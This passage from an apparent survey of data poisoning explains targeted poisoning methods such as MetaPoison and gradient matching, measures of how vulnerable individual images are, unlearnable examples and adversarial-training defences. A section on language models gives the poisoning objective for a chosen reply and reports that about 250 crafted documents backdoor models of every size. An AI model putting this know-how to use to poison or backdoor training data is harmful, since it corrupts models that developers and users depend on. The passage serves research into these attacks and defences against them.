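Between updates of the poison, each surrogate trains for one more epoch, or pass through the data. A surrogate that finishes training starts again from new random parameters. The poison was ineffective with only one surrogate, and the success rate fell from 60 to 51 per cent without the random restarts. The number of unrolled steps mattered less. One step was too few, but two to nine gave similar results. An attacker who does not know the victim's random starting point apparently benefits more from variety among the surrogates than from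 an accurate hypergradient for one of them.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and victim networks trained from scratch. For each pair of classes, the researchers chose ten images and trained six victims per image. With 1 per cent poison, between 40 and 90 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the network type and the classes. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the victim only fine-tuned a pretrained network, about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough to make every attempt succeed.

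The poisoned images did not depend on one another. The attack worked better when the researchers made 5,000 of them and used a random 500 than when they optimised 500 as a set. An attacker who posts poisoned images online therefore does not need the developer to collect all of them.

Huang and colleagues also changed the outer objective. In one version the attacker accepts any wrong label for the chosen image and minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label. With 10 per cent poison, the attack succeeded in all attempts on birds and 95 per cent of those on aeroplanes. When they aimed the method at general damage instead, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that an objective covering many images puts too many constraints on the poison at once.

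### Gradient matching: imitating the forbidden example

If the mislabelled bird were in the training data, every training step that included it would move the parameters along its gradient. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, make poisoned images that push the parameters in the same direction. Let

$$
g_t = \nabla_\theta L\big(\{(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\}, \theta\big), \qquad
g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i),
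$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that would teach the wrong label and $g_p$ is the poisons' own training gradient. The attacker minimises

$$
\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_p \rVert} .
$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The gradients' lengths cancel out. This helps because gradients change greatly in size during training, and no fixed set of images could match those changes throughout.

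The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed at the parameters of one network trained on clean data, so there are no training steps to unroll. Each update of the poison involves only the chosen image and the poisoned ones. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of training. For ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, they estimate that it would take over 500 days on one graphics processor, compared with less than four hours for gradient matching.

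### When alignment lowers the target loss

Suppose the learner takes a training step of size $\alpha$ along $-g_{\text{in}}$, where $g_{\text{in}}$ is the gradient of the loss on all the training data. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_t$, and let $K$ limit how quickly the slope of the target loss can change. The step then changes the target loss by at most

$$
-\,\alpha\, \lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{in}} \rVert \cos\gamma \;+\; \alpha^2 K\, \lVert g_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 ,
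$$

which is negative if

$$
\alpha K \;<\; \frac{\lVert g_t \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{in}} \rVert}\, \cos\gamma .
$$

The angle must therefore be less than 90 degrees and the step must be small enough. If both gradients have length 1, $K = 1$ and $\cos\gamma = 0.6$, a step of 0.1 lowers the target loss by at least 0.05. With a step of 1 the formula allows an increase of 0.4, so it guarantees nothing. (The main text of *Witches' Brew* prints the ratio of the lengths upside down, but the proof in its appendix has it this way round.)

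The condition applies to the gradient of the whole training set, but the attacker aligns only the gradients of the poisoned images. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, each must on average outweigh 99 clean ones. For example, if the average clean image pushes against the wrong label with a strength of 0.005, the average poisoned image must push towards it with a strength of more than 0.495. The attack can still work because clean images produce only small gradients once the network fits them.

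Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training. With clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training eventually makes the network less likely to give the wrong label. With poisoned data the average alignment stayed positive throughout.

They also prove that if the alignment eventually stays above some fixed positive value and the training steps are small enough, the parameters approach a stationary point of the attacker's objective. This explains how ordinary training can solve the attacker's problem locally. The result does not guarantee success, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters while the victim's training passes through many others. Even at a stationary point, the network may still classify the chosen image correctly.

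The table shows how often the three methods produced the adversarial label on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poison. Each figure covers ten chosen images, with eight victim networks trained from scratch for each image.

| Victim | Feature collision | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 52.5% | 35% | 86.25% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.25% | 42.5% | 90% |

The standard errors are as high as 13 points, so the order of the first two methods on the small network is uncertain. MetaPoison also had a smaller pixel limit there, 16 instead of 32, because it did worse with the larger one. Gradient matching's lead on ResNet-18 is too large to be chance.

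On ImageNet, the researchers changed 0.05 per cent of the images by at most 8 units per pixel value, and 80 per cent of attacks on a ResNet-18 succeeded. They generally tested ten chosen images and trained only one victim network for each, so the 80 per cent is probably eight successes out of ten.

Removing unusual images was a poor defence. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 4 per cent poison, a filter that discarded 500 images from the poisoned class caught 248 poisoned images on average, compared with about 200 for random removal. Differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example, reduced the attack's success, but getting the success rate below 15 per cent lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

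### What an average success rate hides

All these figures are averages over chosen images. An average of 80 per cent could mean that attacks succeed four times out of five on every image, or that they always succeed on four images out of five and never on the fifth. Huang and colleagues noticed that success depended more on the image than on the pair of classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later studied these differences on a much larger scale in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*

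One experiment used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes as each of the nine wrong classes. This gave 900 pairs of image and wrong class, each tested in eight trials with 1 per cent poison. The mean success rate was 78.94 per cent, but few pairs were close to it. All eight trials succeeded for 58.67 per cent of pairs, while at most three succeeded for 17.44 per cent.

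To predict which images are hard to poison, Xu and colleagues look at how networks classify them during clean training. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct answers over $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs each:

$$
\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\big] .
$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network from run $m$ after epoch $n$, and $y_t$ is the true label. With 100 runs of 40 epochs, each image gets 4,000 classifications. An image that networks classify correctly from an early epoch onward scores close to 1 and should be hard to poison. If the true label is unknown, the defender can instead use the share of classifications that give the most frequently predicted label.

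The researchers then carried out 72,000 attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 93.83 per cent in the low group and 47.28 per cent in the high group. Three pictures of cars show the same pattern. The one with an EPA of 0.9988 received the adversarial label in 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for the one at 0.6775 and 99 per cent for the one at 0.0275.

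Clean networks nearly always misclassified the last of these cars. Low-EPA groups contain many such images, and some attacks on them would have counted as successes without any poison. Later in the analysis, the researchers excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs because the clean model already gave the adversarial label. The 93.83 per cent appears to include such pairs, so the true contrast is probably somewhat smaller.

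The size of the budget affects how much EPA matters. The next table gives success rates for images of dogs, which are easy to poison.

| Poison | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 26.3% | 58.8% | 73.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Low EPA | 66.2% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 100% | 98.8% |

The two groups are almost equally vulnerable at 1 per cent poison, but they differ by 40 points at 0.1 per cent. More poison does not always close the gap. In a test with ten of the hardest images, going from 1 to 5 per cent poison raised the success rate only from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent. Attacks on ten of the easiest images still succeeded 70 per cent of the time with 0.1 per cent poison.

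EPA ignores which wrong label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues add two measures that depend on it. The poisoning distance is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{clean}}$, give the adversarial label:

$$
\delta = \min\big\{\eta > 0 \,:\, f(x_t;\, \theta_{\text{clean}} - \eta\, g_t) = y_{\text{adv}}\big\} .
$$

The second measure applies Lu and colleagues' theorem on the minimum budget to the model reached by that step. Neither measure requires carrying out an attack.

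They report average minimum budgets of 0.04 to 0.34 per cent of the clean data, depending on the class, compared with 98 to 248 per cent for the badly damaged models in Lu and colleagues' untargeted attacks. Using the formula for ten classes instead of two accounts for only about a factor of four. A model that gets one image wrong lies much closer to the clean model than one that gets most images wrong, which helps explain why targeted attacks succeed with so little poison. A 1 per cent budget was usually above the minimum, so something else must account for most of the failures, such as the victim's training ending at different parameters.

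These measures are useful but rough predictors. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only $-0.144$, which means EPA explained about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was $-0.511$ for Bullseye Polytope, another attack that also works on features. The poisoning distance was usually larger for wrong classes that were harder to induce, but for horses the order was reversed. EPA failed altogether on TinyImageNet, and in one test the images with the lowest scores were the hardest to poison. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training images per class.

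Xu and colleagues conclude that average success rates overstate what attacks can do, and that researchers should report results for the hardest images. This is the right test if the attacker needs the network to misclassify one particular image. But if any of several images would do, the attacker can choose the easiest, and the average understates the danger. Reporting the full distribution of success rates across images would cover both cases.

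### Victims that train differently

The attacker optimises the poison for surrogate models, so it may fail if the victim trains a different kind of network or uses a different training method. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the original tests of several attacks and then changed one condition at a time.

Under its original conditions, feature collision succeeded in 92 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 51 per cent when the learner also used data augmentation, which routinely means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. For a related attack, which surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisons, the success rate fell from 88 to 19 per cent. Changing the optimiser from Adam to ordinary stochastic gradient descent also made models significantly harder to poison, as did limiting every pixel change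 to 8 units. Some of the original "clean-label" poisons had been altered so much that a cat was no longer recognisable.

Gradient matching is sensitive to augmentation too, but the attacker can allow for it. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a single surrogate, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against victims without augmentation and 32.5 per cent of the time against victims with it. Applying random crops and flips to the poisons while optimising them raised the second figure to 91.25 per cent. MetaPoison's success rate fell relatively little under augmentation even without this step, perhaps because poison that works on 24 different surrogates depends less on the details of any one.

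A change of architecture is harder to allow for. The next table comes from Geiping and colleagues, who used Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark with 1 per cent poison, a pixel limit of 8 and 100 trials per victim. Each column is a different victim architecture.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
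| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison made with ResNet-18 worked nearly as well on MobileNet-V2 but hardly at all on VGG11. Adding three more surrogates with the same architecture did not help the poison transfer, but using a mixture of architectures did. The attacker still has to guess which architectures to include. When Geiping and colleagues tested a commercial service that does not reveal its training method, the adversarial label was the top prediction in only one run out of five, even with a pixel limit of 32.

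He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, treat the uncertainty as part of the optimisation problem. They consider every model with a low training loss on the poisoned data, and ask for poison that works even on the one where the attack does worst. This is the pessimistic convention for an inner problem with many solutions. Nobody can search all such models, so the researchers search only near one trained model $\theta^*$:

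$$
\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho} \; L\big(\{(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})\},\, \theta^* + v\big)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta^* \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_\theta \, L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p, \theta).
$$

The outer problem is a strict min-max problem between the poison and the shift $v$.

Suppose one poison gives a target loss of 0.1 at $\theta^*$, but a small shift in the parameters raises it to 3. A second poison gives a loss of 0.5, and no shift of that size raises it above 0.7. The first poison ranks higher under the usual objective. The second ranks higher under the sharpness-aware objective and is more likely to still work after retraining.

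Instead of solving the maximisation exactly, the attacker moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the target loss fastest, $v = \rho\, g_t / \lVert g_t \rVert$, then computes the target gradient at the shifted parameters and uses it in gradient matching. He and colleagues report that this improves targeted, untargeted and backdoor attacks, and takes less computation than using a large set of surrogates. They also report gains when the victim has a different architecture. This does not follow from the formula, since every $\theta^* + v$ belongs to the same architecture as $\theta^*$. Poison that tolerates small parameter changes may depend less on the peculiarities of one network.

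### When the chosen output is text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a prompt $x_t$ and a chosen reply $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the targeted objective becomes a sum over the sequence:

$$
\min_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta^*(D_p)}\big(y_j \mid x_t,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big).
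$$

Making a network misclassify one image corresponds to making a model produce a chosen reply of one token. With longer replies, success also depends on how the developer generates text. A model that gives each of 20 chosen tokens a probability of 0.9 produces the whole reply every time if it always picks the most probable token, but only 12 per cent of the time if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

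The attacker's problem also changes with language models. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient directly. "Clean-label" has no exact counterpart in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict each token from those before it, so anyone who writes a document supplies both the inputs and the labels.

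Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned text a backdoor attack needs. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so a much smaller share of their data had to be poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already argued against using percentages to compare attacks on image classifiers, because the same percentage can have very different effects on datasets of different sizes.

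Since this was a backdoor attack, the attacker must also be able to alter the later prompt. The result does not show how many documents are needed to change the reply to a prompt the attacker cannot alter.

Souly and colleagues built their documents to a fixed pattern and did not optimise them through training, so fewer than 250 better-chosen documents might have the same effect. No published study appears to have solved the bilevel problem for pretraining at this scale. Engstrom and colleagues tested metagradient poisoning only on small images, and repeating a pretraining run several times for each update of the poison would take an impractical amount of compute.

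## Altering every training image: minimised error that ruins a model

An attacker usually causes general damage by raising the loss on true labels, but "unlearnable examples" cause it by lowering that loss. These are training images with faint noise added to minimise the same loss that the learner minimises. A network trained on them still misclassifies most clean images.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed the method as protection for people whose photographs companies scrape without asking. (This is a different Huang from the one who led MetaPoison.)

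### Two minimisations of one loss

The owner of the data adds a change $\Delta_i$ to every training image $x_i$ and leaves the labels alone. No pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, here 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the problem is

$$
\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i).
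$$

Huang and colleagues start with an untrained ResNet-18. They train it for ten steps on the images with their current noise, then adjust the noise on every image to lower the network's loss. They repeat this until the network misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of the altered images, then discard the network and keep the images.

A new ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images altered had an accuracy of 19.93 per cent on clean test images, compared with 94.77 per cent after training on clean data. Random guessing would give 10 per cent. Adding one shared pattern to all the images of a class reduced accuracy slightly more, to 16.42 per cent.

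The method works because training changes a network only to the extent that the network is still wrong. In two-class logistic regression, for instance, the gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong class, which is 0.5 when the model is guessing. If the noise alone brings this probability down to 0.001, the gradient becomes 500 times smaller, and the model learns almost nothing from the picture itself. Test images don't carry this noise, so what the model has learned is useless on them.

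A low training loss is not harmful in itself. A network trained on clean images also has a training loss close to zero, so it nearly solves the min-min problem without any noise. The damage depends on crafting the noise while the network is barely trained, when it can lower its loss more easily by learning a faint pattern than by learning the content of the picture. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the training steps between updates of the noise.

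A related test supports this explanation. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) crafted error-minimising noise against a network they had already trained on clean images. Another network trained on the altered images still classified 61.35 per cent of clean test images correctly.

### Noise that raises the error

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, had already altered whole training sets by tackling the untargeted bilevel problem. They looked for noise that would give a network trained on the noisy images the highest possible loss on the clean ones. A second network generated the noise. In each of 500 rounds, they trained a simulated victim from new random parameters and adjusted the generator so that a single training step on noisy images would raise the victim's loss on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with every training image altered, a small convolutional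 network's accuracy fell from 77.28 to 28.77 per cent. Tao and colleagues needed more than five days to craft this noise, compared with under 40 minutes for noise crafted against a fixed network.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use a fixed network and drop the inner problem. They train one network on clean data, freeze its parameters $\theta_{\text{clean}}$, and solve one of two problems:

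$$
\max_{\Delta} \sum_{i} \ell(\theta_{\text{clean}};\, x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i)
\qquad \text{or} \qquad
\min_{\Delta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(\theta_{\text{clean}};\, x_i + \Delta_i,\, g(y_i)\big),
$$

where $g$ pairs each class with a different wrong class. Either problem is an ordinary evasion attack on the frozen network, except that the altered images then go into the training set with their true labels.

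Fowl and colleagues compared these variants with the earlier methods. In the table, each method alters every CIFAR-10 image by at most 8 units per pixel value, and the victim is a ResNet-18 that reaches 94.56 per cent accuracy on clean data.

| Noise | Network used for crafting | What the crafting does | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Repeatedly retrained | Raises the loss on clean images | 31.10% |
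| Huang and colleagues | Partly trained, updated with the noise | Lowers the loss on true labels | 19.85% |
| Fowl and colleagues, untargeted | Fixed, fully trained | Raises the loss on true labels | 6.25% |
| Fowl and colleagues, class-targeted | Fixed, fully trained | Lowers the loss on wrong labels | 7.25% |

Huang and colleagues had found that error-maximising noise crafted separately for each image does not stop a network from learning, which conflicts with the third row. They used 20 optimisation steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for data augmentation. These differences probably explain the conflicting results, though other details of the experiments may have contributed.

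### Why a chosen wrong class still causes general damage

Suppose $g$ pairs "dog" with "cat". Each picture of a dog then gains faint features that networks use to recognise cats, but keeps the label "dog". A network trained on these pictures learns to treat those features as signs of a dog, so it classifies clean cats as dogs. Because $g$ gives every class a wrong partner, the same thing happens to all ten classes.

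Fowl and colleagues minimise a loss, as a targeted attack does, but they compute it with a frozen network on the training images rather than with the victim's trained model on a chosen input.

Their tests support this account. The victims confused the same pairs of classes as the crafting network. A ResNet-18 fitted 99.99 per cent of the untargeted poisons but correctly classified only 6.16 per cent of the same images without the noise. When the researchers relabelled each poison with the class that the crafting network assigned to it, test accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent, which shows that the altered images contain plenty of useful information but have the wrong labels.

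The number of classes seems to affect which variant works better. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, untargeted noise lowered accuracy from 66.56 to 36.63 per cent, and class-targeted noise lowered it to 1.45 per cent. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes images towards only a few classes, so it predicts the labels poorly and the network does not learn to rely on it.

Feng and colleagues also tried a minimising version, but they scored the trained victim itself, aiming to make it read each handwritten digit as the next one up. The noise could change each pixel by almost a third of its range. Accuracy on MNIST fell to 1.48 per cent, and the victim gave the chosen wrong answer for 79.7 per cent of test digits. Because this error-specific attack covers all inputs, it causes both a chosen pattern of errors and general damage.

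### Noise as a shortcut

The noise from all these methods is easy to classify. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on the noise alone, labelling each sample with the class of the image it came from. The classifiers fitted 91.5 per cent of Fowl and colleagues' untargeted noise and 100 per cent of the other three kinds in the table. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9 per cent of the clean images.

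Yu and colleagues then generated linearly separable noise without any optimisation, and it was about as effective as optimised noise. Generating it for ImageNet took seconds, whereas earlier methods had taken dozens of hours.

Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence that networks rely on the noise. When they gave their trained CIFAR-10 network only the noise generated for test images, it predicted 72.98 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 28.77 per cent for clean test images.

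The shortcut explanation has limits. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) demonstrates unlearnable data whose noise is not linearly separable, so linear separability is sufficient but not necessary to make data unlearnable. It also reports that networks can often learn features from unlearnable data that work on clean images, even when their own accuracy is low.

Researchers also disagree about what "unlearnable" should mean. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), some want accuracy to be close to random guessing, while others want it as low as possible. Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 6.25 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. That is better than 10 per cent if the goal is the lowest possible accuracy, but slightly worse if the goal is to match guessing. A ten-class model could hardly do worse than guessing unless it had learned something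 about the classes.

### Owners who alter everything

Attackers who control a few per cent of the training data have lowered the accuracy of good image classifiers by 10 to 15 points. The noise that Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues add to every image lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 75 to 88 points. The two settings are hardly comparable, because in the second the victim has no clean images to learn from and the person who alters the data is often its owner. Feng and colleagues imagine an organisation that releases data for peer review but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. Fowl and colleagues mention social media companies that want to make scraped pictures useless for training. Such owners can alter every image, but only slightly, because people still need to use the pictures. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that existing attacks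 of this kind usually have to alter all the training data.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when only some of the images are altered. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the mix of altered and clean images, and after training on the clean images alone. Each altered image had its own noise.

| Images altered | Mixture | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
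| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

With 80 per cent of the images altered, the network still reached almost 87 per cent accuracy, about 2.5 points higher than without the altered images. Fowl and colleagues' noise gave similar results. Adding the altered images raised accuracy from 82.30 to 85.34 per cent when 10 per cent of the data was clean, and lowered it from 92.48 to 92.20 per cent when half was clean.

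An owner whose protected pictures end up in a larger collection can therefore expect them to add little to the model, but not to spoil it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* counts protection as successful if a model trained on 30 per cent clean and 70 per cent protected images performs as if it had been trained on only the clean ones. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also found that protected images added only a little accuracy, and its own noise slightly lowered accuracy when it covered 10 to 30 per cent of the data.

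Most of the evidence so far suggests that altered images rarely do much damage when mixed with clean ones, but *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an exception. A network trained on a clean half of the data reached 91.16 per cent accuracy, and adding unlearnable examples lowered this to 69.68 per cent. If other researchers can reproduce such a large drop, altered images can seriously harm a model even when it also trains on clean ones.

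Individuals can still gain some protection by altering all their own pictures. Huang and colleagues did this for 50 of the 10,575 people in a set of face photographs. The trained model correctly identified clean photographs of those 50 people only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. But the model could still tell whether two photographs showed the same person, even for the 50, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other people's pictures.

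### Adversarial training as a reply

A learner who suspects such noise can use adversarial training, which researchers developed against evasion attacks. In each training step, the learner looks for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed images. With $x'_i = x_i + \Delta_i$ for the images as received and $\rho$ for the largest change the learner considers, the problem is

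$$
\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert v_i \rVert_\infty \le \rho} \; \ell(\theta;\, x'_i + v_i,\, y_i).
$$

This is a strict min-max problem, but the learner plays both sides. Tao and colleagues show why it limits the damage. If $\rho$ is at least $\epsilon$, one of the permitted changes is $v_i = -\Delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The worst permitted change is at least as bad as this one, so

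$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, x_i,\, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert v_i \rVert_\infty \le \rho} \ell(\theta;\, x'_i + v_i,\, y_i).
$$

The learner can reduce an upper bound on its loss over clean images it has never seen by lowering the right side. The inequality holds for any model, including a neural network, and does not require convexity, but it does not guarantee that training can make the right side small. The bound is looser than necessary if $\rho$ is too large and invalid if $\rho$ is too small.

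Tao and colleagues also analyse a simple two-class problem in which noise can either raise or lower the error. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Each example has one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ faint features with mean $\eta y$, all with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift every feature by $2\eta$. Error-raising noise moves the faint features' means to $-\eta y$, and error-lowering noise moves them to $3\eta y$.

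With $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 20{,}000$, the best classifier for clean data gets 95.8 per cent of clean examples right. The best classifier for the error-raising data gets only 28.2 per cent right, and the best for the error-lowering data gets 94.6 per cent. Robust linear classifiers with $\rho = 2\eta$ raise the last two figures to 84.1 and 95.8 per cent. Error-lowering noise is almost harmless here because it only strengthens features that already predict the label. Huang and colleagues' noise probably does far more damage because it adds predictive patterns that clean images lack.

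The next table gives Tao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with every image altered by up to 8 units and the learner using the same limit.

| Training data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Feng and colleagues' noise | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Noise towards a chosen wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Error-lowering noise, fully trained network | 61.35% | 86.74% |
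| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training recovered nearly all the accuracy it could reach on clean data. But it lowers accuracy by more than 9 points even when there is no noise, and the drop can be much larger on larger tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The search for the worst change also multiplies the computation. With seven search steps, as in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

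### Noise designed for adversarial training

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, add the learner's search to the crafting problem:

$$
\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\lVert v_i \rVert_\infty \le \rho} \; \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \Delta_i + v_i,\, y_i).
$$

The owner now looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the learner makes the change that raises it most. This requires $\epsilon$ to be larger than $\rho$, because otherwise the learner can cancel the noise completely. Fu and colleagues also average over random crops and flips, because without this step ordinary data augmentation removed the protection against adversarial training.

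The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with every image altered by up to 8 units. They crafted the robust noise for a learner with $\rho = 4$.

| Learner's $\rho$ | Clean data | Huang and colleagues' noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 2 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 4 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

Huang and colleagues' noise had almost no effect at $\rho = 4$, half the value the theorem requires. A learner can therefore defeat it with a smaller radius and lose only about 5 points of accuracy instead of 9. The robust noise worked better, but not for every network. A DenseNet-121 trained on data with the robust noise at $\rho = 4$ reached 81.48 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.27 per cent on clean data.

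The robust noise also worked poorly when only some of the images carried it. With noise on 80 per cent of the images and a learner using $\rho = 4$, accuracy was 88.09 per cent, compared with 79.41 per cent from training on the clean images alone, so the network had learned a good deal from the protected images.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) presents noise that disrupts both standard and adversarial training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes EntF, an attack on adversarial training that makes images of different classes share features. EntF challenges the belief that a learner is safe when $\rho$ is at least $\epsilon$. It does not contradict Tao and colleagues' theorem, because if the classes overlap in features that survive the learner's search, the adversarial loss stays high, and so does the upper bound it sets on the clean loss.

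### Whether the protection lasts

An owner cannot change the noise once the pictures are public, but anyone who has copied them can wait for a better training method. Even in 2021, Mixup, a common augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, raised the accuracy of a model trained on Huang and colleagues' separately altered images to 58.51 per cent.

Recent evaluations have found further weaknesses. *When Priors Backfire* reports that unlearnable examples are vulnerable to pretraining. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a pretrained network already has useful image features and depends less on the noise. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), Ye, Su and Qian used a data set that supports several tasks and found that the altered images still trained models well for tasks such as semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Noise that predicts the class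 of a whole picture presumably does little to help a model outline the objects in it.

Owners now also want protection from image generators. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) counts poor generated images and failed attempts to personalise a generator as signs of success. Classification accuracy on a small benchmark is weak evidence of this protection.

### Reading the aim from clean inputs

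The same minimisation can also produce a narrow failure. When Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise only to the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the trained network misclassified most clean birds but handled the other nine classes almost normally. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found that newer noise reduced accuracy on protected classes to nearly zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. Both studies narrowed the damage by choosing which pictures to alter, without changing the sign of the crafting function. When Fowl and colleagues did change the sign, accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by only one point.

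Whether an attack minimises or maximises its objective therefore shows its aim only if that objective is measured on the trained victim model. The trained model's behaviour on clean inputs is a more reliable test. Errors across all classes indicate general damage, while errors confined to certain inputs indicate a narrower aim. If those errors consistently give the same wrong answer, the attacker probably chose it. A failed attack leaves no such evidence, so its aim has to be judged by the behaviour the attacker was trying to produce.
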